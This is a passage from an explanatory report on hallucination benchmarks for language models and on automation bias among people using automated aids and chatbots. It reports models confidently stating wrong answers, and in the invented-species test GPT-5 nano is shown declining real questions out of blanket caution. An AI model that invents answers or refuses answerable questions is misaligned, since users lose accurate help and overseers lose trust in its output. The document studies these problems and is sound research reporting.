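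Version 1.1 also has a public sample, which developers could train on. There was little sign of this at launch. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### Net score and hallucination rate

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones, and *a* the number of questions on which the model abstained. AA-Omniscience reports two main measures besides plain accuracy:

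Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question scores zero, which would have placed fourth at the 2025 launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a future version could subtract only half a point for an error.

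The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. The others in that group are questions that it answered partially or declined to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. It does not get the other 21% of questions fully right, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Artificial Analysis rounds the published scores, so the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%.

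*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly defined the hallucination rate as wrong answers over total answers. It reported a rate of 88% for a model with 54% accuracy, but those figures add up to 142%, so they cannot both be shares of the same total.

We can calculate how likely an answer on the screen is to be wrong by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of right and wrong answers, ignoring partial ones. Neither measure gives this rate directly. For Fable 5.2, it is 12/91, or about 13%.

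The table compares Fable 5.2 with three other models, using scores from the board and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
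|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 | ≈21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 | ≈7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | ≈2% | 4% | 46 | ≈4% |

Opus 5.5 has a lower hallucination rate than Fable 5.2 but gives more wrong answers. Fable 5.2 is more likely to state a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it lacks the right one much less often.

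The rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.2 learned to answer an extra 1% of the benchmark's questions, all of which it currently declines, it would get 80% right and still get 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). This would slightly lower its score on the Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. The extra right answers would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract about 0.14 for hallucination.

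A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also have a very low hallucination rate if it declines to answer the rest. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The hallucination rate usefully measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it needs to appear next to accuracy.

### Choosing between knowledge and caution

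Fable 5.2 gives about 21 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon at its high setting, and about seven more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining scores 0. Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12 × *L* and Carbon about 58 − 4.6 × *L*, so the two are equal when *L* is about 2.8. Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon is better from there up to about four times, where Gemini 4 Argon overtakes it because it makes even fewer errors.

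Someone writing a pub quiz who looks up every answer before using it should prefer Fable 5.2, because a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, while a refusal gives them nothing to look up. A company whose chatbot answers warranty questions, with no employee reading the replies, should prefer Carbon or Argon, provided that customers can reach a person when the chatbot declines. If they can't, declining leaves them without an answer, and the case for Fable 5.2 becomes stronger.

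Carbon's hallucination rate also depends on the reasoning setting. It is 11% at high reasoning but only 4% at medium, the lowest on the leaderboard. Carbon was at first open only to selected users, but on 10 November Google released it to developers and to subscribers of its most expensive plan (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*).

These break-even points apply only to questions about as hard as those in the test. On easy questions, both models would be right nearly every time, so what they do when they don't know the answer would rarely matter. A user could also tell Fable 5.2 to answer only when it is very sure, which might reduce its errors. AA-Omniscience tests each model with a single set of instructions, so its scores don't measure how much such an instruction would help.

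### What other tests measure

AA-Omniscience measures factuality errors in short answers from memory. SimpleQA, from OpenAI, does much the same with questions closer to general trivia. The SimpleQA paper had already suggested subtracting points for wrong answers, and Jackson and colleagues based AA-Omniscience's net score on that idea. For SimpleQA Verified, researchers at Google selected 1,000 SimpleQA questions, removed duplicates, corrected faulty answers and balanced the topics. Both versions of SimpleQA mainly measure recall.

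Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard that measures faithfulness errors. Each model must summarize documents using only what they contain, and a separate program judges whether the document supports the summary. This takes little knowledge of the world, so a model that scores poorly on AA-Omniscience won't necessarily score poorly here. The false diagnosis of diabetes in the London summary is the kind of error this leaderboard measures.

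FACTS, from Google DeepMind, averages the scores from four tests, in which models answer questions from memory, with web search, from a long document, and about images. A high score on the document test can therefore offset a low score on the memory test. For anyone choosing a model for one of these tasks, the score for that task is more useful than the average.

HalluHard tests models in longer conversations about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Models have to cite sources, and some versions of the test let them search the web. An automated checker retrieves the cited material and assesses whether it supports what the model wrote. In a conversation, an early mistake can become the basis for later answers, which cannot happen in a test of separate questions.

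Another approach is to ask models about things that do not exist. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) made up 200 names of bacteria. Some were odd, such as "Amber Field", and others looked convincing, such as *Solispira lumina*. Some combined a real name with an invented one, as in *Mycobacterium ferrum*. They asked 57 models from 2023 to 2025 how much information was available about each species, and told them to reply "NA" if the name was not real.

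In 33.6% of responses, the models treated an invented species as real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The wording of the question also affected the rate. Llama 3 8B, an older model, accepted 98% of the names with the shortest instructions and 74% with the most detailed ones.

A model could get a perfect score on this test by replying "NA" every time, so Münch and colleagues also asked 22 models about 3,884 real species. GPT-5 nano replied "NA" for about twice as many of these as other models did. Its success with the invented names therefore came partly from a general caution that also made it reply "NA" more often when the species was real.

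### Why rankings disagree

GPT-5, a 2025 model, and its competitor Grok 4 were both evaluated on three of these tests. The SimpleQA results come from the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

| Test | Result | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, no scoring rule stated | Right / wrong answers | 49% / 44% | 49% / 47% |
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Right answers / hallucination rate | 39% / 81% | 39% / 64% |
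| Invented species | Names correctly rejected | 97.5% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is 2.5%, 44% or 81%, depending on the test. Much of the difference between the last two figures comes from the formula. With AA-Omniscience's formula, the SimpleQA rate would be 44/51, or 86%, which is close to 81%.

The formula cannot explain the low figure for invented species, since that test has no correct answers to leave out. That test is a different task, in which a model only has to notice that a name such as *Solispira lumina* is unfamiliar. A question about a county in an Arkansas court case lacks that cue, because the case, the county and the type of question may all look familiar. This resembles the earlier distinction between detecting unanswerable questions and telling right answers from wrong ones.

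The two models also change order. GPT-5 did slightly better on SimpleQA and on the invented species, but Grok 4 was well ahead on AA-Omniscience. Different instructions are probably part of the reason. The AA-Omniscience instructions include a rule that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, while the SimpleQA results in the table come from questions without such a rule. When Kalai and colleagues told the models they would lose a point for each error on SimpleQA, Grok 4 overtook GPT-5 there too. Grok 4 apparently guessed as freely as GPT-5 when it had no instructions about guessing, but less freely when it did.

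Both models are now old, and their scores are of little use for judging current ones, but the reasons for the disagreement still apply. Before comparing two hallucination rates, a reader needs to know what the model had to do, whether it was allowed to decline, and which answers count in the denominator.

### Errors by graders and in answer keys

AA-Omniscience uses a language model to grade answers because people would take a long time to mark 3,000 answers from each of dozens of models. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash for the original version because its grades matched human grades better than three other models' grades did. They do not report how often its grades matched the human ones.

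Some errors may come from the grader's instructions, which contain conflicting examples. The instructions count "100.2 million" as correct when the answer key gives a company's earnings as 100 million, but count "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key gives a profit of 28 million, because it provides more detail than the key. They also require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, yet accept 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73 metres. Whether a model gets credit for a number may depend on which example the grader follows.

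Such errors have a proportionally larger effect on models with low hallucination rates. If the grader marked one right answer as wrong in every 100 questions, Fable 5.2's rate would rise from about 57% to 59%, while Argon's would rise by almost half, from 4% to about 6%. Small differences between the models with the lowest rates therefore deserve little weight.

Answer keys contain mistakes too, and choosing difficult questions makes these mistakes more common. For example, developers might start with 10,000 draft questions, of which 200 have a wrong answer in the key, and discard half of the sound questions because models find them easy. Models almost always "fail" a question with a faulty key, so all 200 of those would remain. Their share of the test would nearly double, from 2% to 3.9%.

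These numbers are hypothetical, but the effect matters more as models improve. If 4% of the answer keys were wrong, they could account for up to a third of the 12% of questions that Fable 5.2 appears to get wrong. The corrections in AA-Omniscience v1.1 and SimpleQA Verified show that both original tests had faulty questions. It would help if benchmark developers published an estimate of how many remain.

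### Detecting invented answers without an answer key

A benchmark can count errors only where somebody already knows the answers. Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues use to find arbitrary answers, needs no answer key. Its steps are:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually about ten, with some randomness in how it chooses its words.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. A language model judges whether each answer implies the other, given the question. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group.
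3. Calculate the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers scatter across the groups.
5. If the entropy is above a chosen limit, warn the user or decline to answer.

The second step requires implication in both directions because one answer may be more specific than another. "In Paris" implies "in France", but not the reverse, so the two belong in separate groups.

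If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the entropy is:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Suppose seven of ten answers to the earlier question about what the cancer drug sotorasib targets give KRAS G12C and three give KRAS G12D. The entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be zero if all ten answers agreed, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

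Without grouping by meaning, ten equivalent answers in different words would also have an entropy of 2.30, as if the model were guessing at random.

A longer text, such as a biography, needs extra steps because it may contain dozens of claims, some true and some invented. Farquhar and colleagues break the text into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measure how much the answers to those questions vary.

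The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues is a simpler version of the same idea, with two answers instead of ten. More answers give a finer measure of uncertainty but take more computation. Both methods rely on a program to check whether two answers mean the same thing. If that program treats G12C and G12D as equivalent, the method will miss a disagreement that should have caused a warning.

When Jackson and colleagues ran a sample of models through AA-Omniscience ten times, the net scores hardly changed. Individual answers could still vary between runs, because changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong largely cancel out over thousands of questions. A stable score therefore does not show that a user who asks one question would get the same answer each time.

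### From test questions to everyday use

People rarely ask chatbots questions like those in AA-Omniscience. The test uses precise questions with one short answer, while a user may describe a problem vaguely and receive several paragraphs. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The questions are also deliberately difficult, so error rates on ordinary questions should be lower. But the test tells models that no answer is better than a wrong one, and users seldom do, so a model may guess more in ordinary use.

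Many chatbots can search the web. This makes recall less important, but a model still needs some knowledge to search well. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about "MCP", the Model Context Protocol, which is a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that does not recognize the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and then faithfully summarize pages unrelated to the question.

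An overall score may also be a poor guide to how well a model does in a particular subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital choosing among those models by net score would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus, although Grok 4 did better on the health questions.

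AA-Omniscience also gives every error the same weight. Under the grader's instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when a software version number is 1.5.0, and the model loses one point, the same as it would for a dangerously wrong drug dose. Medical benchmarks such as NOHARM reflect real consequences more closely by scoring the harm that a model's advice could do to a patient.

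## Flight simulator experiments on people who rely on automated aids

Benchmarks estimate how often a model is wrong, but not how often its users notice. Decades before chatbots, psychologists studied whether people notice a machine's errors by having them operate flight simulators with an automated aid that sometimes failed.

### Monitoring a system while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with 40 people in total. The participants flew a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

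For some people, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine kept changing.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They could see the failures, but they stopped catching them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Constant reliability could be low as well as high, so a predictable system may make people less watchful even if its performance is mediocre.

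### The same task with and without an aid

To find out whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice, researchers need a second group that works without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published such a comparison in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol lined up with a moving circle. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was not completely reliable and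 that the map and gauges were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. These misses are called omission errors. The aided students also made commission errors, following 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

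Even so, the aided group did better overall. Its members averaged about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. However, a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, and the average aided student scored less than one correct response higher. A student who followed the aid when it was right and matched the unaided group on the other 12 events would have scored about 95.

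The students underrated the aid, so misplaced faith in it does not explain this well. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94%. However, the students who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map.

The evidence on commission errors is weaker than the evidence on omissions because it has no comparison group. People without the aid received no wrong instructions, so they could not make the error of following one. A fair comparison would need another source of instructions, such as a human co-pilot who was wrong equally often.

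### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central role in both.

The simulator shows how this could work. A student who looks at the gauges has to look away from the steering task, where the circle drifts off within seconds. Looking away from the gauges is less risky because the aid usually reports any problem. A heavier workload therefore makes each look at the gauges more disruptive to steering, and an aid's good record makes each look less likely to reveal anything new. If failures are rare, students can go a long time without anything prompting them to check the gauges. The alternating routine in the 1993 experiments probably kept people watching because its periods of poor performance reminded them that it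 could fail.

The same account explains commission errors if people follow an instruction without looking at the gauge that contradicts it. They may also look at the gauge but take in little of what it shows.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if practice mostly consists of watching an aid get things right. People who don't check also miss the evidence that would teach them to check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates this with users who learn whether an AI's answer is correct only when they verify it, and otherwise receive a noisier signal biased in the AI's favor. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about people, but it describes how long experience could leave someone with too high an opinion of a tool.

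Instructing people to check an automated aid helps only a little. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group they could verify the aid's instructions and another group they had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

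The prompt made no difference, and neither did a second crew member, although the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems. Students told that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The lesson about typical errors reduced the average to 2.59, about a third lower than in the first group but still 43% of the wrong instructions.

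No form of training reduced omission errors. Students would have had to keep watching all the gauges to catch problems the aid failed to report, even though the aid was supposed to do that for them.

Parasuraman and Manzey state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's lesson did reduce it. Reminding people of their duty may do less than teaching them how errors happen. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which emphasizing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help.

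### Outputs that take more than a glance to check

People in the simulator could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but medical software is often much harder to check. BrainFacts also reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for a torn ligament, with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

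The AI cut mistakes from about 13 in 100 to fewer than four, and bias caused fewer than two of the remaining mistakes. As in the simulator, people did better with the aid but made some mistakes because of it.

The remedy is less obvious for a clinician reading a scan with AI than it is in the simulator. The clinician can verify the AI's reading only by studying the scan again, which is most of the original job. Taking away other tasks would give the clinician more time to look, but someone who has looked carefully and is still unsure may reasonably defer to the AI. Inattention therefore explains why people miss a gauge better than it explains why a clinician accepts the AI's reading of an ambiguous scan.

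### When less checking is rational

Checking takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than the errors it would catch. Let *q* be the chance that an output contains an error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, *d* the chance that a check finds it, and *C* the cost of the check. Checking pays when:

*q* × *L* × *d* > *C*

Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error causes 300 minutes of extra work. Checking saves time on average only when *q*, the share of outputs with an error, is above 2 / (300 × 0.8), which is about 0.8%, or one output in 120. If a check took 20 minutes, the threshold would rise to about 8%. People who leave hard-to-verify outputs unchecked may therefore not be careless, even when the error rate sounds alarming.

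*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them.

People can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who does this. In the simplest version, the chance of finding an error in *s* minutes is 1 − e^(−α*s*), where α measures how quickly the worker finds errors. The worker wants to minimize the time spent checking plus the expected loss from errors that get through:

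*s* + *q* × *L* × e^(−α*s*)

The best checking time is ln(α × *q* × *L*) / α, if this is positive. The share of outputs with an uncaught error is then 1 / (α × *L*), which does not depend on *q*. The table applies these formulas to the example above, with a loss of 300 minutes and an α at which two minutes of checking finds 80% of errors.

| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time per draft | Uncaught errors per 100 drafts |
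|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.8 minutes | 0.41 |
| 2% | 2.0 minutes | 0.41 |
| 1% | 1.1 minutes | 0.41 |
| 0.4% | none | 0.40 |

In the hypothetical office described earlier, a better model left almost as many errors as before because staff checked fewer drafts. The table shows the same effect for a worker who judges everything correctly. A better model saves this worker time, but the number of uncaught errors stays the same until the worker stops checking altogether. Under other formulas for finding errors, that number drifts as the model improves. *Counting the Bandages* tests two predictions from this model of checking on AI reviewers, so how closely people follow it is still unknown.

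A worker who trusts drafts too much loses more time than one who trusts them too little by the same factor. Suppose the true error rate is 4%. A worker who believes it is 1% will check each draft for 1.1 minutes and leave 1.66 errors per 100 drafts, four times as many as they should. Altogether, they lose about two minutes per draft. A worker who believes the rate is 16% loses only about 0.8 minutes per draft.

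The formula also does not specify whose loss counts. If an employee does the checking and a customer suffers from the error, skipping the check may benefit the employee and harm the customer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) calls a related outcome "rational over-delegation". In its baseline model, a worker who knows exactly how often the AI succeeds may still rely on it so much that the quality of the work falls. The problem gets worse when the worker thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time but the true rate is 65%.

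### What would count as complacency

A low rate of checking is therefore not enough to show complacency. A study would have to establish the aid's error rate, how much harm a failure would do, how long a check takes, and what the person could have known about each of these. It would then have to show that people checked less than the situation warranted. Ideally it would record people's checks as well as the errors they missed. To show that automation causes the problem, it would also need a comparison group that works without the aid or with a human in its place.

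The 1999 experiment meets this standard fairly well. It had an unaided group, the students knew the aid was fallible, and a check took only a glance. The students with the aid also seem to have gained little by not looking. They steered no better than the unaided group and found the session just as difficult. If they had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to the steering, they should have steered better.

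However, Skitka counted missed events, not how often the students looked at the gauges. The students were also taking part for course credit, so missing a gauge had no consequences for them. A pilot with the same habits would be dangerously complacent, but it is harder to say this of a student in a simulator. The experiment clearly shows that an aid changes what people notice, but it is less clear that the students were wrong to rely on it.

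### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) applied the same design to chatbots, comparing people with and without the aid. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of relying on their own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when using a calculator.

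The three experiments had 1,372 participants, who worked on seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants with AI could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. GPT-4o is an old model, but this hardly matters because the experimenters controlled its answers.

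In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

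The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. On a puzzle without AI, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, regular users of the chatbot still got 71.3% right when the chatbot was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been correct. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. Incentives and experience evidently affect how carefully people check answers, as the rational account would predict. Still, these participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though it was wrong about half the time.

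The table shows accuracy on all puzzles, including those for which participants never opened the chat.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong | AI available, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | ≈51% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

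Rewards and feedback raised accuracy in every column, but they did not narrow the gap between people with a wrong chatbot and people with no chatbot. That gap was about 12 percentage points without rewards and 19 with them. The unaided figures in this experiment come from only one puzzle per person, so the apparent widening may not mean much.

Shaw and Nave count every case in which someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer as surrender. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. The figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones that come most easily to mind, and people without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong in the first experiment. Some of those who "surrendered" may have already thought of the same wrong answer themselves. The drop in accuracy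 from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares people who had no chatbot with people who had a wrong one.

The experiments also did not observe whether participants checked the chatbot's answers. The data therefore don't distinguish a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing from one who copied the answer at once. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a study of a related effect, did not observe checking either, and its discussion recommends that future work measure it directly. In that study, too, the AI was almost always wrong on the questions by design.

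In the first experiment, having the chatbot available raised average accuracy by about five points, even though it was wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, they would do better without it only if it was wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. Participants may also have expected a well-known chatbot to be right far more than half the time, which would have been a fair assumption outside the laboratory. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not map how people use AI "in the wild".

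The third experiment comes closest to showing complacency, because its participants had money at stake and could see the chatbot's errors as they went along. They also failed to tell good answers from bad ones. But none of the three experiments included a human adviser, and people might have accepted the same wrong answer just as readily from a confident classmate.

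## Medical answers from doctors and from AI: which do readers question less?

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with about 100 people each, in which participants judged short written answers to medical questions from both doctors and AI.

The preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) used 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer patients' questions. GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answered the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if it received no "no" and at most two "maybes". By this rule, 56% of the AI answers were accurate, though that figure is weak evidence about current models. The experiments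 used 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 from doctors.

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor began with "No" and explained that the usual treatment is a tube that drains the air from around a collapsed lung. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help, but that "this is not guaranteed". Answers from both sources averaged 40 to 47 words, much shorter than a typical chatbot reply today.

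### Judging answers without knowing the source

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right for 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the inaccurate ones, which is about what random guessing would give. They still rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5, whether they had guessed right or wrong.

In the second, 96 other people rated answers without knowing who had written them. Except for validity, the figures are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

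| Readers' judgment | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Answer is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Answer is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

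Readers rated accurate AI answers above doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. The other differences from the doctors' scores in the table could be due to chance. Readers accepted most inaccurate AI answers as valid and were about as willing to follow them as to follow doctors' answers.

That is worrying, but the finding is about how readers respond to the text of the answers. The readers did not know which answers came from AI, and the instructions asked them to imagine putting the question to their own doctor. If they questioned an AI answer less, they may well have thought a doctor wrote it.

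Style probably explains part of the preference. Readers rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers. The doctors seem to have typed quickly. One reply about taping an athlete's fingers runs several sentences together and misspells "circulation" as "circulaiton". Scores on a standard readability formula did not differ reliably between the sources, but such formulas mostly count syllables and sentence lengths and don't account for typing errors.

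The label "inaccurate" is also less reliable than it sounds. The four physicians knew they were rating AI answers. When Shekar and colleagues had six other physicians rate answers without naming the source, they found no reliable difference in accuracy between AI and doctors. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Some answers may therefore have been put in the low-accuracy group partly because the raters judged AI more harshly. An answer could also be put in that group with three "maybes" and one "yes", without any physician calling it wrong.

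Nobody sorted the doctors' answers by accuracy, so the experiment had no group of inaccurate answers from doctors. Its results therefore can't show whether readers accept AI errors more readily than human ones.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, which introduces a questionnaire for measuring trust, cites "a recent MIT study" in which participants were "less likely to critically challenge AI-generated guidance". But that study, by Shekar and colleagues, did not measure whether anyone challenged an answer. The closest thing it measured was participants' wish to look for more information, which did not reliably differ between sources.

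### Telling readers who wrote the answer

People may prefer AI text when they do not know its source, yet become warier when they see the word "AI". Shekar and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. Before reading any answers, 100 new participants saw a notice that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers assigned the notices at random, regardless of who had written the answers.

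The notices made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them than when they believed either of the other two notices. The notice had no detectable effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers, though with only about 33 people per notice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. These results don't suggest that the label "AI" made readers less critical.

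Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran a much larger test with 2,280 people in two experiments. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT had drafted the replies, and a physician had edited and checked them. The researchers told some readers that a physician wrote the replies, others that an AI chatbot did, and the rest that a chatbot wrote them and a physician reviewed them.

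Readers rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought a physician alone had written it, but no easier to understand. In the second experiment, they were also more willing to follow it. The differences were small. A randomly chosen reader from the "physician" group would give a higher reliability rating than a randomly chosen reader from the "AI" group about 58% of the time. Telling readers that a physician had reviewed the AI's advice did not improve their ratings, so hospitals may not be able to reassure patients this way.

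Reis and colleagues also offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. In the physician group 19.3% saved it, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the combined group, and these differences could be due to chance. The labels affected people's ratings but had no clear effect on whether they saved the link. Saving a link is much less consequential than taking a medicine, but it is one of the few things participants in this kind of research do besides fill in scales.

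The penalty extends to doctors who use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic if the description mentioned AI, even when the physician used it only for administration. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points with no mention of AI to 3.32 for administrative AI, and to about 3.15 for AI that helped with diagnosis or treatment.

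Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, varied both the advice and its stated source. They asked 1,502 American adults to judge advice labeled as coming from a licensed nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

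On a five-point scale, readers rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. Calling the AI a nurse did not make its advice more credible. Expected advice scored 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, so whether the advice was expected mattered about as much as who gave it. Surprise lowered credibility more for chest pain than for a question about diet.

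Landrum and colleagues found that surprising advice lost about as much credibility when it came from a human nurse as when it came from either of two AI sources. This gives no sign that people are less careful with AI, since less careful readers should have doubted the AI's surprising advice less. A reader who judges advice by whether it sounds right will reject some good advice and accept false answers, including hallucinations, that fit expectations.

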